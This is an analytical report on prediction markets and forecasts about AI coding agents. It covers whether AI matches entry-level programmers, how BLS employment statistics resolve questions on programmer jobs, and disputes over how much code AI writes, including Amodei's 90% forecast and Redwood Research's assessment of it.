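A trader called AdamK thought this was a mistake. He had used research tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to check whether Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code with the right connections to other software, met the criteria. All three gave a yes, though Google's answer wavered. More importantly, he argued that "just out of undergrad" is not a strict standard, that the typical new graduate is no better than the best AI setups, and that the definition did not mention vluzko's personal sense of usefulness. vluzko replied that the standard was being indifferent between an AI and a new entry-level coder, that traders had had almost four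 years to ask for clarification, and that the low price already reflected a consensus.

The point about consensus is weak, because a price of 25% may only have meant that traders could guess which way vluzko was leaning. A better defense is vluzko's comment from before April 2024, which AdamK could have read. In it, vluzko said that the AI must match an entry-level coder. That makes the resolution defensible, even though vluzko used a slightly different test when explaining it in January.

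### The definition against the agents of late 2025

AdamK was clearly right on the first few clauses. By late 2025, coding agents routinely took instructions in plain English, created branches, edited files and wrote tests. They also submitted pull requests, but it is less certain whether anyone would want to merge them.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from open-source projects (METR 2025). Its agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. About 38% of the attempts passed the human-written tests for those tasks, but reviewers found none of the submissions they examined ready to merge. Typical faults were thin test coverage, bad formatting and poor code quality. Opus 4.5 was a much stronger model, so its results would have been better. Junior programmers' first submissions also come back with corrections,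 and METR did not measure how many would have passed the same review.

The clause about managers is the hardest to check. MIT's *Can AI really code?* describes SWE-Bench, the field's standard test, as close to an "undergrad programming exercise". A model has to fix a reported problem, usually by changing a few hundred lines at most. The test doesn't cover programming alongside a human, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can discuss requirements with a manager. AdamK himself agreed that people had to interact with AI differently, and at a different frequency, than with human coworkers.

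Claude's failure on IsaacKing's project is direct evidence of how it handles a larger piece of work. AdamK asked what share of American computer science graduates of 2019 who had found programming jobs could have finished the project in 80 hours with the same amount of feedback, and thought 80% was a very generous upper limit. If the true share is under half, Claude's failure would not put it below the typical graduate, but nobody gave the project to a group of graduates to measure that share.

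Company practice doesn't settle the question either. Fortune (2026) reported in January on engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who had AI write all of their code, and on worries about the entry-level jobs where programmers have traditionally learned the trade. But these engineers were directing the AI themselves. One trader on vluzko's market argued that some junior jobs had already disappeared because a senior developer with an agent could cover the work with no extra effort. In that case AI does the tasks a junior would once have been given, but no AI employee goes through the loop, and there is no obvious moment to resolve the market to yes.

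By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. MirrorCode includes programs that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer months to recreate. A market with vluzko's wording and a deadline one year later would probably be much harder to resolve to no. The remaining argument would be about the managers, because an agent recreating a program alone in a sandbox doesn't discuss with anyone what they want.

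### From benchmarks to jobs

Manifold's "Benchmark Gap" markets measure the delay between AI passing a test and AI doing the corresponding work. This separates uncertainty about the delay from uncertainty about when AI will pass the test, whereas a single date combines them. Someone may expect AI to beat every coding benchmark soon and still think that companies will need human programmers for another decade.

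*Benchmark Gap #3* resolves to yes if "entry level" AI programmers are in industry use less than two years after a model reaches superhuman performance on a competitive programming benchmark. The market stood at 73% in December 2025, and a version allowing five years stood at 92%. The start date is open to dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals. A year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the other division. If the 2026 contest counts as a benchmark, the two-year period ends in 2028. The market's creator will then have to decide what an entry-level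 AI programmer is, the question on which vluzko and AdamK disagreed.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* has a more distant endpoint. It measures the time between a single model beating a set of hard software engineering benchmarks and people no longer being hired as software engineers "as understood in 2025". This endpoint is less drastic than the title, *how long until humans don't code?*, suggests, because the market would still resolve if every software engineer kept their job but became a manager of AI systems. A few employers carrying on in the old way wouldn't prevent it from resolving. If the change comes before a model beats the benchmarks, the answer is zero years.

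In December 2025, the market's expected delay was 8.1 years. That average depends on a guess about the "above 10" option, which held 45% of the probability and has no upper limit. The 8.1 figure assumes that delays in that range average about 12 years. If they averaged 20, the expected delay would be about 11.5 years.

Only five people had traded, for a total of M70, compared with M26,000 on the entry-level market. The options between one and ten years each stood at 5% or 6%, which is about what would remain if all eleven options had started equal and someone had then bought "above 10" up to 45%. The distribution therefore probably reflects little more than one trader's view. The Manifold page showed the same percentages and the same M70 in February 2026, so there had been no visible trades during two further months of progress in coding agents.

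## Programmer jobs: questions settled by employment statistics, 2023 to December 2026

The creator of the entry-level market had to judge personally whether an AI was as good as a new graduate. From 2023, other question writers avoided that judgment by asking how many people would still have programming jobs. They used annual employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which cover about 830 occupations. Traders can't influence those figures, and anyone can look up the starting point. But the figures measure how many people employers pay to program, which depends on much more than whether AI could do the work.

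### Why jobs and automation can move separately

If AI lets each developer produce A times as much software and the price of software falls in proportion, developer employment changes by a factor of A^(ε−1). Here ε is the elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the amount customers buy by about ε%. If A is 2, companies need 41% more developers when ε is 1.5 and 29% fewer when ε is 0.5. A question about job losses could therefore resolve either way after the same productivity gain, depending on ε.

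TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, thinks mass unemployment of developers is unlikely soon, because people still have to design new products and check that the software matches the design. That would change if companies could produce software without human labor. Until then, AI could write nearly all code without reducing the number of developers. Other platform questions directly measure how much code AI writes.

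Jobs can also disappear without AI. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table of official household-survey data, shows that the number of full-time computer programmers fell 30%, from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Vault, a careers site, lists overseas outsourcing among the reasons for the occupation's more recent decline. A recession would also reduce hiring, and a job count alone can't separate these causes.

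### How the BLS counts jobs

Most of the platform questions rely on Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the estimates for May 2025 combine six half-yearly rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022. The bureau uses these responses to estimate each workplace's mix of occupations, then scales the result to recent figures for total employment. The survey leaves out the self-employed.

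Pooling three years of responses makes the estimates more precise but slow to change. Suppose every employer cut developers from 20% to 16% of its staff just after a May round and replaced them with other workers. A year later, only two of the six pooled rounds would include the change. If all rounds had equal weight, the published share would be 18.7%, a fall of about 7% instead of the true 20%. The full fall would take three years to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns about this delay in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and says that it "does not encourage" using the data to study changes over time, as the forecasting questions do.

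Forecasters did not get the May 2025 estimates until May 15, 2026. By then the count was a year old, and some of the responses behind it dated from before most companies had tried a coding assistant.

### Software developers and computer programmers

US statistics split the people most readers would call programmers into two occupations. In May 2025, the US had 1,687,890 software developers and 92,230 computer programmers, or about 18 developers for each programmer. Developers work out what users need and design the software, while programmers turn the design into code and test it. Some developers also write code, but this is not their primary responsibility, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Computer programmers' work is therefore closer to what coding AI first learned to do, although software development is closer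 to what people usually mean by a career in software.

The BLS classifies workers by their duties, whatever their job title. If a job fits two occupations, BLS guidelines favor the one that requires more skill. A programmer who hands the coding to AI and spends the day on design could therefore become a developer in the statistics without changing jobs. If 10,000 programmers were reclassified this way, the number of programmers would fall by 11% and the number of developers would rise by 0.6%.

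Some of this has probably happened already. In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to automate repetitive programming tasks and also expects some higher-skilled tasks to move to developers.

The choice of occupation can reverse the direction of a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported official projections for 2023 to 2033 of 17% growth in software development jobs and a decline of about 10% in computer programming jobs. Programming jobs have declined much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected. The BLS once expected the number of programmers to fall from 147,400 in 2022 to 130,800 in 2032, but its count for 2024 was already 121,200.

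Manifold's question *Will the bureau of labor report that there were more computer programmers* compares 2030 with 2023. One trader plotted the old BLS tables, saw a long decline that began before ChatGPT, and bet the price down from 80% to 20%. The price was 1.6% with 79 traders in April 2025 and 2% with 81 traders by March 2026. The low price is weak evidence of what traders expected from AI, because extending the old trend gives the same answer.

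### Barnett's market on developers

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had put Marcus's tests on Metaculus, created a Manifold question about US software developers, who outnumber programmers. It resolves to yes if BLS data show that their employment fell by more than 15% from 2023 to 2028. In April 2025 the market's probability was 50%, with 54 traders.

A yes resolution would require a sharp reversal, because the official count of developers rose by 24% between May 2021 and May 2025. The reversal would also have to come early, because the May 2028 estimate will pool survey responses from as far back as November 2025 and would only partly reflect a collapse in late 2027.

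The market resolves to N/A if the BLS publishes no suitable figure before 2030, or if it substantially changes how it defines or counts software developers. Barnett alone decides whether a change is substantial. The government revised its occupational classification in 2000, 2010 and 2018, and another revision at that pace would arrive around the time the market is due to resolve. The outcome could then depend on Barnett's personal judgment, which the use of official statistics was supposed to avoid.

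### A 25% cut, attributed to AI

Manifold's *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%* resolves YES if the number of programmers falls by at least a quarter from its 2022 level by January 1, 2032, and either the BLS or at least two credible outside sources attribute the fall to AI. Its probability was 38% with 19 traders in September 2024 and had risen to 80% with 20 traders by July 2025.

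The rise came with one additional trader and about M1,050 of trading, so it may reflect one person's change of mind, but it was reasonable. Fortune had reported in March 2025 that programming jobs were down to about half their dot-com peak. A 25% fall from the baseline of 147,400 would leave 110,550 programmers. The employer survey later put the number at 92,230 in May 2025, and adding the self-employed, who made up 6% of the occupation in 2024, brings the total to about 98,000. The two series don't match exactly, but this total is far enough below 110,550 that the numerical condition has probably been met already.

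The remaining condition is the cause of the fall. The market resolves to no if sources attribute it mainly to something other than AI, such as an economic downturn. But two newspapers could blame AI while labor economists blame offshoring and reclassification, and the criteria include no rule for choosing between them. Two credible sources that blame AI should be easy to find, so 80% seems reasonable as a forecast of the resolution, though it would be too high as an estimate of the chance that AI caused most of a 25% fall.

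### A wager that the data could hardly settle

In 2025, the venture capitalist Brian Brackeen and the journalist Christopher Wink bet a cheesesteak on whether the US would have more software developers in June 2026 than in June 2025. Wink said it would. ShuckleLord turned the bet into a Manifold market, *Will there be more software developers employed in the United States*. The market stood at 49% in July 2025 and at 69% in May 2026, when it had 23 traders.

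The criteria accept either OEWS or the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. When trading closed on May 31, 2026, the newest OEWS count was for May 2025, a month before the bet's period began. ShuckleLord had anticipated delays and preferred the household survey if the OEWS data weren't ready.

The two surveys can give very different counts. Fortune's figure of roughly 350,000 programmers, which seems to come from the household survey, is almost four times the OEWS figure. People describe their own jobs in the household survey, and presumably many call themselves programmers when an employer would report them as developers. Monthly figures for one occupation also come from a small sample, so sampling error alone could decide a close bet.

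One trader who commented on the bet expected developer employment to recover because Congress was about to reverse a tax change that the trader blamed for unemployment among software engineers. If that was right, Wink could win because of tax policy, and the result would not be evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

### Questions without an official count

Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024), question 35324, compares the number in 2030 with the number in 2024. In February 2025, the median of 16 forecasters was 91.5% of the 2024 level, with a middle half from 56.9% to 121.7%. They gave a 10% chance to a rise of more than 50%.

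Some of that uncertainty may be about how programmers would be counted. No agency surveys programmers worldwide the way the BLS surveys American employers, and the archived page gives no resolution source. It also lists a resolution date of December 31, 2029, although the question is about 2030.

News reports can also settle a question. To resolve YES, Manifold's *Will some U.S. software engineers be negatively affected financially due to AI* needed three articles from reputable news organizations by the end of 2025. The articles had to report that some US software engineers had lost income, job security or "hiring velocity" because of AI. The creator, CarsonGale, promised not to search for articles, so traders posted candidates in the comments. One was a *Wall Street Journal* article about companies that had become more selective in hiring developers as they adopted AI coding tools. One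 trader objected to an article about Klarna because the company is Swedish.

The market, which had 194 traders, resolved to yes on January 1, 2026. One trader had complained that such articles were certain to appear whether or not AI had harmed any engineer. Another gave the title's claim only a 30% chance of being true but expected a yes because of how the media would portray AI. Read literally, the title is almost as easy to satisfy as the criteria, since "some" could mean a handful of people among 1.7 million. But traders who read it as a claim about engineers in general were betting on a different question from the one CarsonGale would resolve. The resolution is good evidence that newspapers reported harm, but only weak evidence of its extent.

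Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will agree with the statement that AI will* (2025) and its companion questions are about the results of a survey of developers by the software company JetBrains. Four forecasters gave a median prediction that 15.3% of respondents would expect AI to replace human developers entirely. The forecast on a companion question was that 67.8% would worry about AI coding reducing demand for human developers.

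### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus made the most careful use of employment statistics in its *Labor Automation Tournament*, announced in April 2026 with 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes. The results appear on the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which covers 15 occupations, along with wages, working hours, graduate unemployment and other measures. Forecasters predict the percentage change from 2025, rather than whether it will cross a threshold such as 15% or 25%, so their forecasts can express both mild and severe outcomes.

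Anyone can take part, but Metaculus also employs five Pro Forecasters, who must explain their reasoning. It chooses Pros from its top scorers who have at least 75 scored questions and a history of clear comments. The Pros' forecasts go into the same community prediction as everyone else's. If the five Pros were the last to update on a question with 42 forecasters, the weighting formula would give them over a third of the total weight.

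Metaculus will award $10,000 in 2031 for accurate forecasts on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 in 2036 for those on later questions. The remaining $5,000 of prize money was for good comments posted before September 2026. With the payouts so far off, forecasters have little financial reason to keep a 2035 forecast up to date, though some will do it for their reputation or out of interest.

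Metaculus resolves the occupation questions with OEWS data. If the BLS changes its categories, Metaculus will use a crosswalk, a table that matches new categories to old ones, to recover the 2025 definition. Barnett's market might be annulled in that case. But a crosswalk can't correct for people moving between occupations as their duties change, or for the survey's slow response to changes in employment. The 2027 estimate will share two of its six rounds with the 2025 estimate, so even a sudden loss of developer jobs in 2026 would only partly show up in it.

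### The forecast for developers

Metaculus question 42613, *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, had 57 forecasters in August 2026. Some of the factors they listed concern how the BLS counts developers. For example, they expected more developers to become self-employed, which would lower the official figure even if those people kept writing software. Among the economic factors, high salaries make developers tempting to lay off, while cheaper software could lead companies to start more projects.

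The table gives the median change from 2025 that Metaculus showed on June 5, 2026 and six months later, with the middle half in brackets.

| Year | June 5, 2026 | Forecasters | December 5, 2026 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.97% (−7.44% to +4.35%) | 41 | −1.38% (−6.48% to +2.51%) | 42 |
| 2030 | −7.85% (−24.49% to +9.65%) | 42 | −6.65% (−21.86% to +5.30%) | 45 |
| 2035 | −8.11% (−35.02% to +25.30%) | 42 | −10.41% (−31.77% to +4.86%) | 61 |

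The medians hardly moved, and in different directions. The 75th percentile of the 2035 forecast changed more, falling from +25.30% to +4.86%. In June, forecasters still took seriously the possibility that AI would create a boom in developer jobs. By December, they gave only a one in four chance to growth of more than about 5% in ten years. Part of the change probably came from new participants, since the number of forecasters had grown by almost half. Disagreement among forecasters, which Metaculus measures as the distance between the average forecaster's curve and the combined one as a share of the question's range, also fell, from 17.0% to 12.1%.

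In December, developers had the largest expected decline by 2035 of the 15 occupations, followed closely by financial specialists at −9.66%. The Pro Forecaster Nathan Metzger, quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers*, calls software development "#1 on the chopping block" and sees almost no chance that the law will protect it. Adonis da Silva, another Pro, finds it plausible that AI will be "awesome" at software development within two years without eliminating the job.

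A third Pro compares developers with photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, although digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete. The lower quartile of the crowd's forecast for developers is a smaller fall, 22% by 2030. Most forecasters evidently expect employers to keep needing developers for some work after AI can write the code.

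These forecasts also make the 2025 probability on Barnett's market look high. A straight line between the lower quartiles for 2027 and 2030 gives about −12% in 2028, so the Hub's crowd would put the chance of a 15% fall by then at less than one in four. The starting years differ, but that could justify a probability of 50% only if there were many more developers in 2023 than in 2025.

### Fewer developers on higher pay

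Metaculus also asks about the median hourly wage. The forecasts are probably adjusted for inflation, since a 3% rise over ten years would otherwise mean a severe pay cut in real terms for the whole country. Each question had 24 forecasters in June. By December, the 2030 question had 28 and the 2035 question had 38.

| Wage change from 2025 | June 5, 2026 | December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, 2030 | +7.13% (−2.00% to +13.93%) | +3.93% (−1.93% to +14.53%) |
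| Developers, 2035 | +13.25% (−4.34% to +25.56%) | +9.65% (−1.15% to +28.43%) |
| All employees, 2030 | +1.17% (−4.96% to +6.59%) | +1.51% (−3.10% to +6.89%) |
| All employees, 2035 | +5.17% (−4.36% to +13.45%) | +3.00% (−4.07% to +11.25%) |

Forecasters became less optimistic about developers' pay but still expected it to grow faster than other people's. That could happen even if the number of developers fell. AI could make the remaining developers more productive, and companies might then compete for them. Median pay would also rise if companies stopped hiring juniors, because removing the lowest-paid workers raises the median even if nobody gets a raise. We therefore can't tell from the wage questions whether the market for experienced developers is healthy or the entry-level jobs that vluzko's market was about are disappearing.

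### Against the official projection

In August 2026, the BLS projected that the number of software developers would grow by 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, a gain of about 175,000 jobs. The crowd's median forecast of −10.41%, applied to the OEWS count, would be a loss of about 176,000. The official figure was inside the middle half of the crowd's forecast in June but well above that range by December.

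The official projection has been falling too. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the previous one, which was 16% growth from 2024 to 2034.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in the target year and technological progress in line with history. The agency adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence. It calls the result a scenario, not a forecast, and says its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before. A forecaster who expects unusually fast progress can therefore disagree with the projected number without disputing the agency's work.

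Metaculus uses the official projection for total US employment, about 3% growth over the decade, as a baseline for a world with little or no AI. This is too simple, particularly for software, because the BLS expects demand for AI products to create developer jobs. Its projected 10% growth in developer jobs therefore already includes some effects of AI, so the 20-point gap between the two developer forecasts is not an estimate of how many jobs AI will destroy.

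### What the stagnation question can isolate

To separate AI's effect on employment from other causes, Metaculus also asks for conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition holds. One version of *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* assumes that progress on AI benchmarks stagnates, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. Another assumes that real GDP grows. Both cover total US employment, not developer employment. On December 5, 2026, the median forecasts for 2035 were as follows:

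| Change in total US employment, 2025 to 2035 | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection | +3.5% | – |
| If AI benchmarks stagnate | +0.69% | 48 |
| If real GDP grows | −1.18% | 41 |
| No condition | −2.24% | 61 |

The unconditional forecast is 5.7 points below the official projection and 2.9 points below the stagnation forecast. Forecasters seem to associate those 2.9 points, about half of the total gap, with further AI progress. The rest must have other causes, which could include existing AI. Forecasters also mention demographics and low immigration.

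The difference between a world where AI keeps improving and one where it doesn't is larger than even 2.9 points, because the unconditional forecast includes some chance of stagnation. If forecasters put that chance at s, the difference is roughly 2.9/(1 − s) points, or about 3.7 points when s is 20%. The formula is exact for averages but approximate for medians.

AI's effects on jobs would keep changing even if benchmark scores stopped improving. Forecasters on the question point out that a model as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could become cheap enough to run for hours, and that people will learn to get more out of existing models. Companies could go on replacing workers for years with AI no better than today's. The comparison can therefore measure only the effect of further improvement, rather than the total effect of AI.

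A world in which AI stagnates could also differ in other ways. For example, investors might panic and cause a recession. Forecasters on a companion Metaculus question about stagnating AI funding mention the dot-com crash. Suppose half of the worlds with stagnating benchmarks also have a crash that lowers employment by 4%. The average employment forecast under stagnation would then be 2 points lower than if AI had stopped improving and nothing else had changed. Treating the conditional forecast as the effect of halting AI would make further AI progress look less harmful to jobs than it is.

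At least one Pro Forecaster set this problem aside and forecast what would happen "all else somehow being equal (never mind how)". That is probably the more useful question, but others may have forecast the literal one, which includes crashes. Some forecasters also answered only one of the two questions. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same group, probably the Pros, which would remove that difference but not the ambiguity. If benchmark scores keep rising, the condition won't be met and the forecast can't be scored.

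Applying the result to developers requires a further guess. Forecasters expect developer employment to fall by more than four times as much as total employment, and developers already use AI more than most workers do. Cheaper access to existing coding agents might therefore reduce developer jobs considerably even if benchmark scores stopped rising, while leaving total employment almost unchanged. Showing how much of the forecast 10% decline depends on better AI would require a conditional version of question 42613.

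## Who writes the code: questions on AI's share, 2024 to 2026

Employment figures don't measure how much code AI writes. Forecasting platforms posted other questions directly about AI's share, often after a technology executive had made a prediction about it.

### Two markets from one leaked remark

In June 2024 Matt Garman, the new chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, told employees that most developers might not be coding in 24 months. The remark became news that August, after Business Insider obtained a recording. In the full sentence, quoted by DailyAI (2024), Garman added "or some amount of time" and said he couldn't predict exactly when. He was describing a change in the job rather than the end of it. He said that coding is just the language we use to talk to computers, and that the real skill is working out what to build.

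Manifold's *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?* used the prediction's deadline but left out its hedge. Traders immediately asked what "most" and "could" meant, and one called the prediction a textbook case of using vague words to avoid being wrong. The creator then proposed definitions under which the answer would be yes if more than half of the people who wrote code for a living would be more effective at their jobs if they completely stopped writing it.

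This is a demanding test, because a developer who works best by typing just one line in a hundred counts towards a "no" resolution. One trader expected such cases to be common, since a skilled programmer can often write a line faster than describe it in English. The test is also hypothetical, so no statistic could settle it. The market stood at 5% with eight traders in July 2025.

A trader called coproduct created Manifold's *Will 50% or more of AWS developers stop coding for AWS* as a more objective question. It resolves to yes if a credible source states that at least half of the developers who worked for AWS in early September 2024 were laid off or moved to jobs outside software engineering within two years. The price was 11% with 35 traders in February 2025 and 10% with 38 traders a year later.

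These criteria are easier to check, but they don't measure what Garman was talking about. If every AWS developer handed all coding to AI, worked better as a result and kept the job title, coproduct's market would resolve to no. Yet Garman would have been right about AWS, and the first market would have strong evidence for a yes.

The latest archived copies of both pages predate their 2026 deadlines. The AWS market should almost certainly have resolved no, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon employed more software developers than two years earlier, despite cutting 14,000 corporate jobs in 2025. That comparison covers all of Amazon and doesn't track the individual developers employed in 2024, but AWS could hardly have removed half of its developers unnoticed.

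The first market is harder to judge. In February 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that engineers at major technology companies had stopped writing code. But JetBrains' 2026 survey of developers, summarized in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026), found that AI generated only 47% of new code. If developers still write about half of the code themselves, most of them presumably don't think they would do better by stopping. Habit and employers' rules could also explain why they continue, so the market seems likely but not certain to resolve no.

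### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction of this kind in March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where it wrote essentially all of it. He presented the second claim only as a possibility, but a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

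Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions, fit the code to other people's work and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

Other executives gave very different numbers. IBM's Arvind Krishna responded the same week, saying AI might write 20–30% of the code. Communications of the ACM reported that in April Mark Zuckerberg guessed AI would do perhaps half of Meta's development within a year.

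Amodei's forecast seems to have directly prompted few markets, and Metaculus doesn't seem to have a question on it. The closest match is a Manifold market on whether a major technology company other than Anthropic would report, before April 1, 2026, that at least 98% of its code was AI-generated. The deadline is about three weeks after Amodei's twelve months ended, and 98% is a fair reading of "essentially all". By June 2026, the market had closed at 4% with 59 traders, but Accrue's *Richard Branman*, a page that tracks its creator's markets, did not yet show it as resolved.

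This market could resolve yes only on an announcement, so a company whose code was 99% AI-written would not have counted if it published no figure. The best case for a yes was OpenAI, where an engineer had said in January that AI wrote all of his code, but he was describing his own work and not reporting for the company. Google announced 75% three weeks after the deadline. The right answer therefore looks like no, but that is weak evidence about Amodei's earlier and more definite forecast of 90%.

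### What a percentage of code measures

AI's share of code depends on what counts as AI-written and which code is included in the total. If a programmer accepts an autocomplete tool's suggestion for the rest of a line, that text may count as AI-written even if the programmer then rewrites it. Companies can count only lines merged into the shared codebase, or all code that anyone runs, including scripts that people use once and delete. They can also count whole commits or pull requests in which AI played some part.

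Counting AI-assisted changes instead of AI-written lines can make AI's share of code look much larger. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups by late 2025. If agents assist with 55 of 100 equally large changes and write 60% of the lines in those 55, they write 33% of all the lines.

The figure can also refer to either new code or everything a company has. If a codebase of 100 million lines grows by 10 million in a year and AI writes 75% of the additions, AI has written less than 7% of the whole. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" came from software, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. He probably meant new code. Taken literally,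 his remark describes all the code in the repos, which would be far more impressive than 75% of new code. TechSpot reported the remark as 20–30% of the code in some projects, a third meaning. A market that relied on press reports of this remark could resolve differently depending on which report its creator read.

A worldwide share is harder still, because the average developer's AI share can differ from AI's share of all code. If nine developers each produce 100 lines, 40 of them written by AI, and a tenth developer's agents produce 9,000 lines, the average developer's AI share is 46%, but AI has written about 95% of the code. A survey that asks developers about their own work measures roughly the first number. Amodei's phrase "90 percent of the code" seems to refer to the second.

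The second number may have passed 90% in 2026. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion in 2026. If people kept making a billion commits a year and AI made the rest, AI's share would be 93%. This is a very rough estimate, since AI already made some of the 2025 commits and agents may commit their work in smaller pieces than people do.

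### Fifty percent and ninety percent at Anthropic

By October 2025, seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had tested it at Anthropic, the company where it was most likely to be true. It used public statements and private conversations with staff to estimate that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged there. If all useful code counted, including scripts that run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

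If AI wrote half of Anthropic's merged code and all of its throwaway scripts, Anthropic would need four lines of throwaway code for every merged line to bring AI's total share to 90%. With 100 merged lines and x lines of scripts, AI's share is (50 + x)/(100 + x), which reaches 90% when x is 400.

Suppose two Manifold users had each created a market on whether AI would write at least 90% of Anthropic's code by October 2025. With the same facts about Anthropic, a market that counts merged lines would resolve to no, at 50%, while one that counts everything useful would resolve to yes, at 90%. The second result is also fragile, because if people had written just 5% of the scripts, AI's share would be 86% and that market would resolve to no as well.

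| What counts, in October 2025 | AI's share | Was it 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines across Anthropic | about 50% | No |
| Merged lines on a minority of teams | around 90% | Roughly |
| All useful code at Anthropic | probably nearer 90% than 50% | Perhaps |

Redwood Research thought the natural way to read Amodei's forecast was to count merged lines of code. It included code that nobody would have written without AI, if it was the kind employees might write, but excluded code that AI generated to train other AI. On this basis, the forecast was wrong. The author expected AI to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei spoke.

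Redwood's author also estimated how badly Amodei had done. A forecast of "three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. The author, who had expected a miss, claimed a little over one bit of credit against Amodei, meaning the author had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei had. The penalty is modest for such a prominent prediction, though the author never published a full distribution to compare with Amodei's.

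### Amodei's defense

Amodei did not agree that his prediction had been wrong. In an autumn 2025 conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, he said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected that he had an incentive to exaggerate and had never clearly withdrawn the first statement. But it also said that people often misinterpret him, and praised him for making predictions at all.

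His fuller defense came early in 2026, in Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential*. The 90% had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, he said, but it was "a very weak criterion". Critics had wrongly heard him say that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described a series of milestones:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of them.
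3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers.
4. AI does 100% of today's tasks, while engineers find higher-level work.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He is right that his original remarks did not predict the fifth step, since they listed things programmers would still have to do. But "at some places" is a much weaker claim than one about "the code", and his March 2025 sentence did not mention Anthropic. The forecast was therefore too early for merged code at his own company, and even less accurate for the industry as a whole.

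Amodei's prediction was more accurate about the direction of change than about the date. According to Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, weeks before he made the prediction. By May 2026 it was more than 80%. A forecast of no change would have been much less accurate.

Even the May figure doesn't establish exactly when Claude's share of merged code passed 90%. Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that ordinary software generated automatically. If the measured share was exactly 80%, and about 11 of the other 20 lines in every 100 were generated this way, Claude would have written about 90% of the code written by people or AI. Redwood's window of nine to fifteen months could therefore be right or slightly too early, depending on what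 the unattributed lines are.

Both sides agree that the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, already "write" all the software that computers run. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would produce less than twice as much if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

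Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the forecast, said AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code by then, but argued that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI's share is 90% even though it hasn't replaced any human-written code.

Amodei has since moved on to the third and fourth milestones. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, he suggested that AI might be only six to twelve months from doing most or all software engineering tasks end to end. The forecast period ends in January 2027. If someone first listed the tasks, this forecast would make a better prediction market than the 90% forecast did.

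### What companies and surveys reported

Public figures from 2026 vary even within one company. In January, an Anthropic spokesperson put AI's share of code at 70–90%, according to Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code*, while Fortune quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying "pretty much 100%". Anthropic later explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas its figure of over 80% covered only merged lines. Redwood Research had drawn the same distinction the previous autumn.

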